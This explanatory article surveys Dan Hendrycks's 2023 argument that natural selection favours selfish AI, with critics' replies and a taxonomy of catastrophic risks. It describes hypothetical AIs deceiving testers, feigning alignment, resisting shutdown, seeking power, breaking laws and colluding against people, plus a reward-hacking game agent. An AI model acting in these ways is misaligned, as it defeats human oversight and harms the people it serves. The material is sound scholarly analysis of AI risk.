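# Natural selection and the AI race in the catastrophic risk overviews of 2023

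## The two 2023 papers and the ideas behind them

An AI race is competition among companies or states that pushes them to build and deploy artificial intelligence faster, or with less human control, than they would choose if their rivals held back. The usual explanation is economic or strategic, that competitors take less care because they fear falling behind. In 2023 the machine learning researcher Dan Hendrycks offered an explanation from evolutionary biology. He argued that competition acts on AI systems as natural selection acts on animals. Developers and users copy some systems and drop others, and the copied ones influence later systems. After enough rounds, most systems have the traits that helped their predecessors spread, and those traits may be bad for people.

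Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco. Many people first heard of it in May 2023, when leading researchers and company heads signed its one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. His evolutionary argument appeared in two papers, one before the statement and one after it.

### The papers

Hendrycks, the sole author, released *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* as a preprint in March 2023 and last revised it in July. He makes the main argument in the first half, then responds to people who hope that evolved AI might turn out kind and discusses possible remedies, from better training objectives to regulation. In May he published a short version, "The Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI".

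In June 2023, Hendrycks and two colleagues at the Center, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside, included the argument in a much broader survey, *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, which they revised until October. Each of its four main chapters covers one source of catastrophe, and one of them is about the AI race. That chapter covers military competition, then competition between companies, and then "evolutionary pressures", in a section they describe as drawing heavily on the March paper. They kept that paper's two main steps, that natural selection breeds selfish behavior and that natural selection may come to dominate AI development. They cut most of the scholarly apparatus, reduced a long discussion of how altruism evolves to a paragraph, and removed the philosophy of moral progress.

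Both papers address a wide audience. In a footnote to the survey, the three authors explain that they usually write for empirical AI researchers but chose imagery, stories and a simplified style here because they think the topic matters to everyone. The drawback is that Hendrycks argues from examples such as lions, cuckoos and a Parisian dog that supposedly pushed children into the Seine to earn steaks for rescuing them, and rather little from measurement. He conjectures that changes that take thousands of years in nature could take a year among AI systems. Neither paper measures how strong the selection is.

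### Lewontin's conditions

The argument does start from a definition, which sets it apart from looser talk about machines "evolving". In 1970 the geneticist Richard Lewontin listed the conditions under which a population evolves by natural selection. Hendrycks gives them as follows:

- **Variation:** individuals differ in their traits.
- **Retention:** later versions tend to resemble earlier ones.
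- **Differential fitness:** some variants spread more than others.

Fitness here means only how much people or machines copy a variant, imitate it or keep it in use, relative to the alternatives. This definition doesn't involve genes, and neither does the Price equation, the formula biologists use to track how a trait changes in a population.

Hendrycks's main example from outside biology is the web browser. Early browsers such as Mosaic and Netscape Navigator did little more than display static pages. Variation came as later browsers offered different features, such as the tabs, video, extensions and pop-up blocking in Google's Chrome. Retention came from programmers keeping most of the previous release and adding patches. Browsers differed in fitness because users downloaded some and abandoned others. Microsoft's Internet Explorer stayed in use for a long time, partly because some websites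 required it and Microsoft refused to let people remove it. But people left as it broke on more and more pages and became known as slow and insecure. Microsoft issued the final version in 2022. Its replacement, Edge, runs on the same underlying technology as Chrome, so Google's design now spreads through a competitor's product as well as its own.

Hendrycks thinks natural selection can act on things that don't reproduce biologically. Retention in his sense requires only that each generation be similar to the one before. An idea that students learn from their teachers meets this condition, and so does an AI system that a company builds by modifying last year's model or imitating a rival's.

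In an appendix he states the conditions more carefully, following the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. A trait evolves by natural selection if individuals vary in it, if it correlates with how much information an individual leaves behind *and is part of the reason for it*, and if the variation is passed on without the copying process itself pushing the trait in some direction. The browser example shows why the causal condition matters. At its peak, Internet Explorer was everywhere, and so was every quirk of its design, but the quirks spread because Microsoft controlled its own operating system. Likewise, if a chatbot ships on a billion phones, its manner of speaking may be common without having helped it spread.

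The fact that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions does not establish much by itself. In *The Selfish Machine*, a detailed reply to Hendrycks, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI can satisfy the conditions, but they point out that the conditions are minimal and that a population can satisfy them to very different degrees. Hendrycks's own appendix supports this point. He lists ten things that qualify, including legal systems, musical genres, languages and car designs, and adds that he does not think all of them are dangerous. Car designs are not agents, and political parties cannot exist without people. He concludes that natural selection among AI systems is assured and that only its intensity remains open, but several other things are also unknown. Strong selection among browsers mostly produced better browsers, so a further argument has to show that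 the traits that spread among AI systems will be harmful.

For the survey, Hendrycks and colleagues replaced the browser example with social media recommendation algorithms, where the version that wins is bad for the customer. Platforms refine whatever keeps people scrolling and drop the rest, and a company that declines to use addictive formats loses ground to those that do.

### Collective action problems

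That last example can be explained well without biology, as a collective action problem, in which choices that suit each actor leave all of them worse off. Hendrycks illustrates this with fishing. Each fisher does best by catching as much as possible, because one boat's restraint would hardly help the stock, so the stock collapses even though no one wanted it to.

The survey gives a grimmer version, with invented figures. Suppose military leaders see a 10 percent chance of losing control of an autonomous AI weapon and a 99 percent chance of losing a war without it. If they believe the war is a fight for survival, they may accept the 10 percent risk. If their opponents reason the same way, both sides take on the extra risk and neither gains much of an advantage.

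This kind of trap can arise between just two generals who each decide once. It requires people who can see, at least roughly, what they are choosing and what their rivals are likely to choose. It does not require copying, inheritance or a population of variants.

### Older versions of the idea

The idea that machines evolve and may displace their makers is nearly as old as Darwin's theory. The Press in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed the letter *Darwin Among the Machines* on 13 June 1863, less than four years after *On the Origin of Species* was published. Samuel Butler, then a sheep farmer and later a well-known novelist, wrote it under the pen name Cellarius. He regretted that he knew too little natural history to sort machines into genera and species, but he suggested that the pocket watch had descended from "the cumbrous clocks of the thirteenth century" and that clocks might one day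 go extinct like the dinosaurs.

Butler also wrote that "subservience to the use of man" plays the part among machines that natural selection plays among animals and plants, so useful machines multiply. From this he concluded that "we are ourselves creating our own successors". People would go on feeding and repairing the machines until man was to the machine what the horse and the dog are to man. He expected the machines to be kind masters, since they would still depend on people to reproduce, but he closed by calling for the destruction of every machine on earth. It is hard to say how serious he was, since he also looked forward to "a fertile union between two steam engines". When the newspaper reprinted Butler's *Darwin Among the Machines* in 1935, its editors noted that he had developed the same ideas in the chapters on machines in his novel *Erewhon*.

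Like Butler, Hendrycks thinks machines are selected through human use, but he does not share Butler's reassurance that they would look after people. He thinks AI systems could eventually do without people and would then have no more reason to look after humans than humans have to look after ravens.

Generalized Darwinism, which came in between, is the project of stating natural selection abstractly enough to cover more than living things. Darwin had already applied his theory to languages. The biologist Richard Dawkins coined the word "meme" for a unit of culture that spreads from mind to mind, and described natural selection as a kind of recipe. In 1995 the philosopher Daniel Dennett described it as an algorithm, a procedure that runs on any material that meets its conditions. Boudry and Friederich credit this tradition with making the subject rigorous. They observe that many earlier forecasts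 about machines assumed that evolution progresses toward perfection, which made intelligent machines look like the next step.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom had challenged that assumption long before the current AI race. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), he argued that past progress may have been luck and in any case does not guarantee more. He described two ways in which evolution could keep producing complexity while destroying what people value. In one, minds that run as software outsource more and more of their functions to specialized modules because doing so is more efficient, until society is rich and busy but nobody in it is conscious. In the other, the workers remain conscious, but the fittest of them do nothing but drudgery. Bostrom did not predict either outcome, but he claimed that if evolution did tend that way, the only way to avoid it would be a "singleton", a world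 order with one decision-making power at the top that could change which traits are advantageous.

Ten years later, in his book *Superintelligence*, he gave a chapter to "multipolar" scenarios, in which no single agent takes over the world. *Superintelligence 17*, a post for an online reading group on the book, summarizes one of the mechanisms. If every new AI receives resources from a common pool, the population will probably grow until resources run short, because selection favors whatever reproduces most. Programs would reach that point much sooner than people because they can be copied so quickly.

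Hendrycks also assumes many AI systems and no single winner, which he considers more realistic than one system becoming all-powerful overnight. Bostrom's digital minds copy themselves, whereas in Hendrycks's account people do most of the copying at first, by buying, deploying and imitating products, and AI systems take over later. Bostrom asked for an agnostic attitude to the future, but Hendrycks thinks the world will get selfish AI by default.

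### Two analogies with evolution

Writers on AI risk compare AI with evolution in two quite separate ways, and it is easy to slide from one to the other.

One comparison with evolution concerns the training of a single model. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers toward whatever scores better on a measure the developers picked. Evolution, similarly blind, adjusted our ancestors toward leaving descendants. Yet people do not want descendants above all else. Bostrom remarks that anyone who did would be donating sperm or eggs as often as possible, and that most people have no great desire for reproductive success as such. They want sex, love and perhaps a child or two, and they use contraception. His point was that human nature is poorly matched to modern conditions. People who worry about training take the same fact as a warning that a model might perform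 well on the developers' measure and still pursue something else. This worry would remain even if the world had only one laboratory and one model.

The other comparison, which is the subject here, concerns many systems competing in a market or a military contest. The variants are whole systems and designs, and customers, developers, generals and eventually other AI systems decide which ones spread. The concern is which traits become common, and trouble can arise even if every system does what its owner asks. For example, a sales agent might deceive customers because its owner told it to, not because it acquired the wrong goal in training. If it outsells its honest competitors and other firms copy it, the population of agents still becomes more deceptive.

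Hendrycks draws this line himself in a table that contrasts his view with the view that "unreliable training causes misalignment". On that older view, he writes, the AI intends to disempower humanity, and aligning an AI with a person is enough. On his own view, selfish behavior requires no intention, and a group of well-aligned systems can still produce results that nobody wanted. He complains that earlier work depends on flaws in training, which he considers a fragile basis for a forecast, whereas he considers selection a robust process. That seems a little unfair, because many who worry about training think wrong goals are its ordinary result and would not call them flaws. The survey also separates the two ideas, covering the goals of individual systems in its chapter on rogue AIs and selection among systems in its chapter on the AI race.

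The two processes can also influence each other, which may be one reason people confuse them. For example, an accident of training can produce a model that flatters its users, and the market can then determine whether flattery spreads.

The argument from "instrumental convergence" is often made alongside these two analogies but doesn't depend on either. Several authors have argued that staying in operation and gathering resources help with almost any goal, so a capable AI would tend to do both, whatever its history. Boudry and Friederich set this argument aside to focus on selection alone.

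### What selection would have to explain

In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks and colleagues first describe the pressures on armies and companies as dilemmas in which incentives lead everyone to a bad outcome. They then write that "we can re-frame this" as a trend that results from evolutionary dynamics. The re-framing may be a new insight or only a change of vocabulary.

Hendrycks's definitions make the second possibility hard to dismiss. He sees little use in distinguishing natural selection from deliberate choice by people. If a company picks the more competitive of two systems, he calls that natural selection, and he accepts that nearly all industrial AI development qualifies. But on that definition, "selection is shaping AI" means almost the same as "companies compete over AI", which no one disputes. Boudry and Friederich, by contrast, object that even a ruthless market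 is unlike the blind process that made animals selfish, because people with foresight choose what to build and buy.

The evolutionary account of the AI race would add to the economic one if it explained events that competitive incentives do not. Incentives explain well enough why a company would release a system it considers risky. They explain less easily how a trait that no developer wanted and no customer noticed could spread merely because the systems that had it stayed in use longer, or how a trend could continue after the people who began it had lost the power to stop it.

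## The argument that selection favors selfish AI

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, rests his case on two premises. Slightly tidied, the argument runs:

1. Evolution by natural selection tends to produce selfish behavior. Altruism evolves only in limited circumstances, and AI development does not provide them.
2. Natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because competition and selfish behavior by AI systems may weaken whatever safety measures people adopt.
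3. So the most influential AI agents of the future will probably be selfish.

An agent here is an AI system that pursues goals with some independence. "Selfish" is a technical term that roughly means spreading at the expense of others, though its technical meaning causes problems.

If selection only *may* dominate, it follows only that the leading agents may be selfish. Hendrycks states this claim with varying confidence. In outlining the argument, he writes that evolutionary forces "could" have this effect, but by the end of the paper AIs "will likely be selfish". The main claim of his 2024 lecture slides, which share the paper's title, is that advanced AIs *will* be selfish because natural selection *will* dominate. Throughout, he allows that unprecedented coordination among companies and countries could stop selection, because selection depends on competition.

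Hendrycks uses two short fictions in the paper to show what he thinks is at stake. In the first, a laboratory called OpenMind discovers a simple recipe for human-level AI and sells it so cheaply that nobody builds a rival. Its researchers are trustworthy, and their intentions shape nearly all advanced AI. In the second, many companies adapt many different agents to their own purposes and check them less each year, because the checks rarely find anything and rivals have stopped checking. Hendrycks considers the OpenMind story highly improbable, and the rest of his argument concerns the second story, in which selection has a population of agents to act on.

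### How AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions

Hendrycks expects variation mainly because users want different things. Armies will want agents for defense, companies will want agents that raise profits, and individuals will adapt a general assistant to themselves. Several agents can also work in parallel. He adds that groups decide better than individuals, citing Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result that a majority of fairly reliable judges can outdo a single expert. But the theorem assumes that the judges make their mistakes independently, and AI systems that learn from much the same data may well make the same mistakes. He thinks people could add useful variety to these groups at first, but would eventually contribute no more than toddlers would to a jury of adults.

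Developers meet the retention condition whenever they copy, modify or imitate earlier models. Even when they train from scratch, they reuse the architectures, datasets and training environments that worked before. Hendrycks thinks the condition still holds when progress is rapid, provided each version resembles the one before it. That seems right, but it doesn't settle which traits carry over. Developers may keep an architecture for ten versions but notice a tendency to resist shutdown and train it away after one.

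Hendrycks borrows the idea of convergent evolution to argue for differential fitness. Eyes and camouflage evolved separately in many branches of life, and he guesses at traits that might similarly recur among successful AI systems. One is usefulness, since people adopt what helps them. Another is *seeming* useful. People who train AI systems reward the answers they believe to be true, including mistaken ones, so a system can do well by telling users what they want to hear. Seeking power may also help, because an agent with more money and influence achieves more for its owner, who then has reason to keep it.

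Self-preservation is the most interesting item. Hendrycks imagines two systems, one easy to remove and the other so entangled in daily operations that removing it would be expensive. People eventually remove the easy one, so after some years most of the systems still running are hard to remove, even though nobody chose them for that reason and the systems needed no wish to survive. Hendrycks (2023), in *The Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI*, uses this to answer skeptics who ask why people couldn't just turn a dangerous AI off. Someone considering only competitive incentives would have no reason to look for this effect. But software companies also make their products hard to leave on purpose, so in practice it would be difficult to tell whether a system was hard to remove because of selection or because its maker intended it.

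The list contains both good and bad traits, and the argument holds only if the bad ones win out. The economist Tyler Cowen doubted that they would in *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), a post on Marginal Revolution, the blog he co-writes. He pointed out that people copy and recommend the AIs that please them, as when they preferred GPT-4 to the model before it, so for a while at least AIs will evolve to please. He did not think most people want a ruthless assistant, any more than they want a ruthless employee. People could also tie an AI's reward to the interests of whoever hired it, as in the contracts economists study for hired agents, and could stop investing in AIs that shirked. Cowen found little of this in the paper and asked for a formal model.

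### "Never break the law"

Hendrycks expects selection to favor the harmful traits, and he supports this mainly with an example about side-constraints, the rules that limit how an agent may pursue its goal. In his less optimistic story, companies give their agents open-ended goals, such as planning a marketing campaign. One company adds the rule "never break the law". A less responsible company tells its agent not to get caught breaking the law, or to risk getting caught when the fines would not exceed the profits.

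The lax agent can do everything the strict agent can, as well as some illegal things. It may seldom use those extra options, but it does better when breaking the law helps it reach its goal, and equally well the rest of the time. Hendrycks concludes that agents with weaker side-constraints will generally outperform those with stronger ones, and he expects companies and governments to adopt whatever performs best.

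This assumes that the lax agent commits a crime only when the gain, *g*, is greater than the expected penalty, *pF*, where *p* is the chance of detection and *F* is the penalty. Its average profit per crime is then *g* − *pF*, so on average it never does worse than an agent that obeys the law. In an invented example, a gain of 10, a 5 percent chance of detection and a penalty of 100 give an average profit of 5.

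The lax agent comes out ahead only if it judges the risk correctly. If the true chance of detection is 20 percent and the agent believes it is 5, each crime loses 10 on average and the strict agent does better. The lax agent's advantage also depends on everyone treating the two agents alike. Suppose a profitable crime is available in one job out of a hundred, so that the lax agent's advantage averages 0.05 per job. If clients would pay an extra 0.10 per job for an agent they could trust to obey the law, the strict agent would earn more. But clients can pay for that only if they can tell the two apart, and so far nobody has a dependable way to determine whether an AI agent will obey the law.

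In the *Time* article, Hendrycks gives a version of the example without AI. He writes that most businesses follow the law, but where stealing trade secrets or deceiving regulators is very lucrative and hard to detect, a business that does it will most likely beat its more principled competitors. Ordinary greed explains this misconduct, because an executive sees that it is profitable and orders it.

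The evolutionary version also covers a case that Hendrycks mentions in the paper's executive summary but could have developed further. People cannot see how an AI system reaches its results, so they judge it by the results. A company may therefore copy the most profitable sales agent on the market without knowing that the profits come from fraud. Lawbreaking then spreads through companies that never chose it, and an observer who knew only the companies' incentives and intentions would not have predicted this.

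Hendrycks also announced the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum in Dan H's *AI and Evolution* (2023), where a commenter called EJT raised a different difficulty. The strict agent in the example follows rules but isn't necessarily kind, and an AI that cared about people could break rules too, for instance by deceiving its developers if that were the only way to stop a more dangerous system from taking over. So the example favors flexible agents over rigid ones, but not necessarily selfish agents over caring ones. This is a fair point about the logic, though many people would still worry about an AI that lies to its developers for humanity's sake.

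### What counts as selfish

Hendrycks calls behavior selfish if it helps spread an agent's own information, often at the expense of others, and altruistic if it helps others spread theirs. An animal's information is mainly its genes, while an AI's could be its code, its design or habits that other systems imitate. An agent can be selfish without intending anything, as when the lancet liver fluke makes an ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat them both.

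The definition counts some apparent altruists as selfish. A worker bee that dies stinging an intruder is selfish as a carrier of information, because its death protects relatives that carry much the same genes. For the same reason, Hendrycks usually describes AIs as selfish if they help one another but not people.

He counts an AI as behaving selfishly if it automates a task and leaves someone jobless, even if it has no idea what a human being is. His other examples include an AI that pleads with its owner not to turn it off, one that helps to build systems so complicated that only AIs can run them, addictive products, and "deceptive alignment", in which an AI pretends to share its developers' goals until it is powerful enough to pursue its own. In the later survey, Hendrycks and colleagues describe selfish traits slightly differently, as those that expand AIs' influence at the expense of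 humans. Influence is different from the number of copies, because a spam filter that runs on a billion computers may have much less influence than a single system that advises a head of state.

In the premise that selection produces selfish behavior, "selfish" has its technical sense. The premise is then nearly true by definition, since selection favors whatever spreads. The phrase "at the expense of others" adds little, because in a market almost anything that gains customers takes them from something else. An obedient accounting program that replaces a clerk is therefore selfish in this sense.

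By the conclusion, "selfish" has come to imply motives and foresight, which the accounting program lacks. Hendrycks writes there that the most influential agents "will have no motivation to cooperate with humans". He also writes that the problem becomes especially hazardous if AIs *intend* to act selfishly, because a highly intelligent agent could anticipate people's attempts to contain it.

EJT called behavior *evolutionarily* altruistic if it reduces the agent's fitness and increases another's, and *functionally* altruistic if it comes from real concern for the other's welfare. A parent who looks after a child out of love is functionally altruistic but evolutionarily selfish. A babysitter who works long hours for strangers, purely for the money, and has fewer children as a result is evolutionarily altruistic but functionally selfish. If people prefer to copy AIs that seem to care about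 them, then caring could be an excellent way for an AI to spread. An uncaring AI could pretend to care, but it would need patience, an understanding of its own situation and some skill at deceit. EJT suggested that developers might weed out uncaring systems before they became capable of this.

Boudry and Friederich similarly object that Hendrycks is worried about selfishness in the ordinary sense, while the sense that applies to all evolving things also covers meek and obedient animals. They use dogs as an example. One could say that the genes of cocker spaniels manipulate breeders by giving the dogs floppy ears and soft fur. That would be true in a way, but nobody could infer from it whether the dogs bite.

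Hendrycks could use "selfish" in one sense throughout if he accepted a weaker conclusion, that the most common AI systems will be those that spread best, even when this harms people. This would still cover lost jobs, addictive products and dependence on systems that people can no longer do without. To conclude that AIs will deliberately work against people, he needs a separate reason to expect such motives. He explains in his appendix that selfishness does not entail power-seeking or self-preservation, because an agent may spread its information better by giving resources to similar agents or even by sacrificing itself. Yet in the main text he sums up deception, power-seeking and weak moral constraints as "selfishness".

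### Why cooperation might not extend to people

Many animals help each other. Vampire bats regurgitate blood for hungry neighbors, and sterile ants spend their lives working for the queen. Hendrycks therefore goes through the standard explanations of cooperation and asks whether any would make AIs treat people well.

*Direct reciprocity* means helping someone who is likely to return the favor. It requires repeated meetings, and the expected return has to outweigh what the helper gives up. *Indirect reciprocity* works through reputation, since others are more willing to help those known to be helpful. Hendrycks thinks both would work between people and AIs of about equal ability but would stop working once AIs were far more capable, because people would have little to offer in return. AIs might still reciprocate with one another. He doesn't consider whether reputation could protect people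 if AIs judged potential partners by how they treated the weak. Humans sometimes judge each other that way, but this has done little to protect farm animals.

In the slides, Hendrycks adds commerce to the list and dismisses it on the same grounds. He argues that trade gives even unrelated strangers a reason to cooperate, but that AIs will gain less from trading with people as they improve. Economists would qualify this, because comparative advantage means that a party that is worse at everything can still gain from trade by specializing in what it is least bad at. But comparative advantage does not guarantee that the weaker party will earn enough to live on.

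According to *kin selection*, a gene for helping relatives can spread because the relatives often carry the same gene. The condition for this is Hamilton's rule, *rb* > *c*, where *c* is the cost to the helper, *b* the benefit to the recipient and *r* their relatedness. For full siblings *r* is one half, so the benefit must be more than twice the cost. In the paper Hendrycks reverses the inequality, saying that the ratio of cost to benefit must be *greater* than relatedness, but the slides state it correctly, and his conclusion follows from the correct version. Between a person and an AI, *r* is close to zero, so no ordinary benefit would be large enough to satisfy the rule. Between two copies of one AI model *r* is close to one, so kin selection would make AIs nepotistic toward each other.

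Hendrycks remarks that people are much more closely related to cows than to AIs and would not want AIs to treat them the way people treat cows. He is comparing genes here, although elsewhere he counts every kind of inherited information. A language model that has learned from human writing shares a great deal of information with people. This would probably not protect anyone, since a model could preserve human writing without keeping people alive.

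*Group selection* favors traits that help a whole group beat other groups. Darwin's example was a tribe whose members would sacrifice themselves for the common good. Hendrycks replies that a mixed group of AIs and people would lose to a group of AIs alone, unless the people added something. Competition between groups can also make them harsher to outsiders, and he cites chimpanzees, which cooperate within their troop and are vicious toward others. EJT thought he underrated group selection, because AIs might be able to read each other's code, recognize fellow altruists and exclude cheats, and such groups could do well. But their altruism would benefit other AIs, so this doesn't really answer the worry about people.

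That leaves moral reasoning. Perhaps a more intelligent agent would work out what is right and do it. Hendrycks objects that this requires three things to be true at once:

- Moral claims can be true or false, and reason can discover which.
- The true ones are good for humans when AIs apply them.
- AIs that know about morality act on it.

He thinks it would be foolish to stake the future on all three. Most of his examples are about whether true morality would suit humans. A powerful AI that wanted to maximize the total pleasure of all sentient beings might decide that people use too much space and energy and replace them with digital minds. An AI that followed Immanuel Kant's ethics would refuse to kill or deceive people but might not care whether they flourished. The philosopher John Rawls asked what society people would design if they did not know their own place in it. Hardly anyone who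 tries this considers that they might turn out to be a cow, and AIs might leave humans out in the same way.

Several of these steps depend on AIs becoming far more capable than people. Hendrycks supports that assumption partly by writing that microprocessors operate at least a million times faster than neurons, and that at this ratio an AI would have the equivalent of 11 days to think in one second of human time. A processor's cycle isn't a thought, so the comparison shows at most that AIs could think very fast. The arguments that reciprocity, commerce and group selection would fail all depend on this gap in ability, because they assume that people have nothing useful left to contribute. Kin selection would fail even without the gap, because AIs and people are unrelated at any level of ability. The doubt about whether an agent will do what it knows is right applies to any agent. The lawbreaking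 agent and the system too entangled to remove don't require the gap either, so those parts of the argument could apply to fairly modest AI.

Until the gap appears, people own the computers, pay for the electricity and decide which systems to keep, so an AI that refuses to cooperate is unlikely to last. Many generations of AIs may live under those conditions. The paper leaves open whether, and how quickly, they would lose their cooperative habits once cooperation stopped benefiting them. If AI generations pass in minutes, as Hendrycks thinks they could, selection might remove the habits quickly. But selection would have to keep acting on AIs after people had lost control of it, and by then the AIs might influence what their successors were like.

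### The remedies and their limits

Hendrycks thinks no single remedy is enough. He compares them to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in different places, so that a stack may block what one slice would let through.

He begins with objectives, which are what developers reward during training. Badly chosen objectives encourage cheating. In one boat-racing game, an agent learned to circle endlessly through the same three targets, crashing into other boats and catching fire, and it scored more points than agents that finished the course. (He also says that a colonial bounty on cobras led people in Delhi to breed them, a story Marginal Revolution calls "likely outright false".) To keep a single value from overriding the others, he suggests a "moral parliament", in which the AI would simulate delegates for different moral theories, in proportion to how likely people think each theory is to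 be true, and act on the bargains the delegates reached. If utilitarians held 40 percent of the seats and Kantians and virtue ethicists held 30 percent each, the Kantians might support measures to make people happier in return for a promise not to replace humanity.

But an agent can behave well only while someone is testing it, as Volkswagen's cars did when their software detected an emissions test. Hendrycks argues that if a few AIs in a large population can hide their selfish tendencies, people will shut them down less often than the others, and natural selection will make the ability to hide more common. Boudry and Friederich answer that an AI would hide selfish motives only if it already had some, so the argument risks assuming what it sets out to prove. This objection seems a little too strong, because any account of natural selection begins with a few variants that already have the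 trait. Their other objection, which is harder to answer, is that for the process to be Darwinian, deception would have to grow over many generations of AIs, each slightly more selfish than the last, without developers ever noticing and selecting effectively against it.

Hendrycks's next group of remedies works inside the AI. An *artificial conscience* is a separate module that reviews each action an agent considers and blocks the immoral ones, whether or not anybody is watching. Researchers could also inspect a neural network's internal workings for signs of deception, perhaps with the help of other networks. He admits that networks may remain too complicated for this. Checking that an AI reports its beliefs honestly would not be enough either, since it might sincerely believe that a dangerous plan was safe. People often deceive themselves, and in one survey he cites, 94 percent of academics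 placed themselves in the top half of their field.

For populations of AIs, Hendrycks proposes an "AI Leviathan", named after Thomas Hobbes's book about the state. A large group of AIs, with help from people, would band together against any AI that tried to dominate or exploit the rest. He bases the idea on the anthropologist Christopher Boehm's account of how early human groups ganged up on would-be tyrants. The arrangement fails if one AI is stronger than all the others combined, and it would be catastrophic if the AIs colluded against people. Hendrycks has just argued that AIs will tend to side with one another, so it is odd to rely on them for protection. His answer is to make AIs artificially dependent on people, for example by designing them to function properly only when people are doing well. He concedes that AIs may eventually evolve ways around this.

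Finally, he wants governments to regulate AI roughly as they regulate aircraft, requiring approval before release, and to negotiate treaties like those on nuclear and biological weapons. He describes aviation rules as "written in blood" and thinks AI rules must come before the accidents.

Giving AI agents a conscience or a better objective has a weakness by Hendrycks's own reasoning, because it changes one agent at a time. If a conscience makes an agent slightly less profitable, companies that leave it out gain an advantage. He makes much the same point about artificial selection in the appendix, arguing that developers who select for safety may lose to others who don't. Regulation and treaties do better because they change everyone's incentives. An economist would also recommend them for an ordinary collective action problem, so much of the practical advice does not depend on biology.

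Hendrycks urges people not to give AIs rights for the next several decades, and not to build AIs that can suffer or would otherwise deserve rights. Rights would take away people's power to decide which systems continue, and on an evolutionary view that power matters more than almost anything else. The ordinary account of racing companies gives no particular reason to think about AI rights.

### How the view differs from accounts of flawed training

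Hendrycks's table of contrasts with the flawed-training view covers much more than intent. Some of the other rows follow, in his terms for both sides. Misalignment means a mismatch between what an AI does and what people want.

| | Flawed training | Evolution |
|---|---|---|
| Which AI matters | One system, inside the leading laboratory | Many agents, acting in the world |
| What the dangerous AI is like | A fanatical optimizer, or "idiot savant" | A form of life, or an invasive species |
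| Misalignment | Any amount means doom | Some amount is inevitable |
| Pursuing a goal to the extreme | What an AI will do | Can reduce fitness |
| The outcome to prevent | An AI suddenly wipes people out | People become a second-class species |
| The remedy | One airtight technical solution | Various technical and social measures |

The row on extremes is the most original. Hendrycks argues that selection would tend to remove AIs with senseless obsessions. Writers on AI risk often imagine an AI that wants only to make paperclips and takes over the world to make more. He thinks such an AI would do badly among competitors that didn't waste effort on paperclips.

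He is not consistent about this. He also describes *fitness maximizers*, AIs that can edit their own values and choose to care only about spreading. He argues that AIs that keep any other value lose out, so eventually all successful AIs converge on the same goal and displace whatever is in their way. Such an AI is again a fanatical optimizer, but it maximizes fitness instead of paperclips. The first selfish behavior he lists is deceptive alignment, which researchers who study flawed training had already developed as an idea.

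Hendrycks also claims that his approach makes AI risk no longer speculative, since some selection is certain to occur. But Lewontin's conditions do not determine the direction of selection, which depends on what customers, regulators and rivals reward. For example, strong selection by customers who could detect dishonesty would produce honest agents.

Hendrycks now seems to think the idea belongs with collective action problems. His 2025 textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, covers evolutionary pressures, with a section on selfish behavior, at the end of its chapter on those problems, after the prisoner's dilemma and bargaining theory. It discusses deceptive and power-seeking systems in a different chapter, on the safety of single agents.

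## How risk overviews classify the AI race

In their June 2023 survey, Hendrycks and colleagues sort AI catastrophes into four groups by source and assign a type of cause to each.

| Source | Type of cause | What happens | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Intentional | Someone uses AI to do harm on purpose | Bioterrorism, mass surveillance |
| AI race | Environmental or structural | Rivals push each other into unsafe choices that benefit nobody | Autonomous weapons, rushed products |
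| Organizational risks | Accidental | A company or laboratory makes a mistake with a system it doesn't fully understand | A leaked model, a bug in training |
| Rogue AIs | Internal | An AI pursues goals its makers did not intend | Deception, power-seeking |

One accident described in the risk overviews happened at OpenAI. Researchers were training a model to write helpful, uplifting text, and while tidying the code they reversed the sign of its reward. Overnight the model learned to produce the hateful and sexually explicit text that the code now rewarded. The accident did not require a rival or a terrorist.

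"Structural" means that the cause lies in the competitors' situation. Even if everyone in a race means well and every AI system works as its owner wants, the result can still be bad for all the competitors.

### The military race

The race chapter begins with autonomous weapons, which find and attack targets without a human decision. Hendrycks and colleagues expect them to make wars deadlier and easier to start. Voters tend to turn against a war as their own soldiers die, so a government that attacks with machines risks less opposition at home. The technology was already arriving in 2020, when an AI beat a human F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights and a drone in Libya probably hunted retreating fighters with no human oversight.

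AI could also make cyberattacks cheaper and harder to trace. In 2015 a Russian military unit broke into Ukraine's power grid and left more than 200,000 people without electricity for several hours. If the victim of such an attack cannot tell who did it, the attacker has less reason to fear retaliation, and the victim may strike back at the wrong country. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that AI might help defenders more than attackers.

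*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* treats automated retaliation as the greatest danger of military AI. When one side speeds up its decisions, the other has less time to respond and hands more decisions to machines. The paper compares the danger to the Flash Crash of 2010, when trading algorithms reacted to one another and wiped out about a trillion dollars of stock value within minutes, though the market soon recovered. In a "flash war", a false alarm would set off an automatic counterattack, and the other side's systems would respond before people had time to step in.

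A false alarm of this kind nearly had terrible consequences in 1983, when Soviet computers indicated that the United States had launched several nuclear missiles. Protocol required the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, to treat the attack as real. A machine following the protocol would have passed the warning on, but Petrov judged it a malfunction and did not.

The story "Automated Warfare" combines these elements. Officers ask AI systems for advice and find it better than their own judgment. When a new weapon shortens the warning time before an attack, they reluctantly let the systems control retaliation. They would prefer everyone to automate less, but they don't trust their enemies to hold back. Then a system mistakenly detects an attack and strikes. The other side's systems strike back, and the war ends before anyone understands how it began.

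This story does not require evolution. The officers understand the danger and accept it because they fear losing, like the leaders in the survey's example who prefer a 10 percent chance of disaster to near-certain defeat. The story would end the same way if each side had designed its own systems from scratch, though armies might well copy one another's most successful ones.

### The corporate race

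The first problem among companies is haste. When Microsoft launched its AI-powered search engine in February 2023, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that "a race starts today". Within weeks the search engine's chatbot had threatened users. Sam Schillace, a Microsoft executive, had written in an internal email that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about things the company could fix later. Hendrycks and colleagues also cite older industrial disasters, including the Ford Pinto, the Boeing 737 MAX and Bhopal, where they blame competitive pressure for neglected safety.

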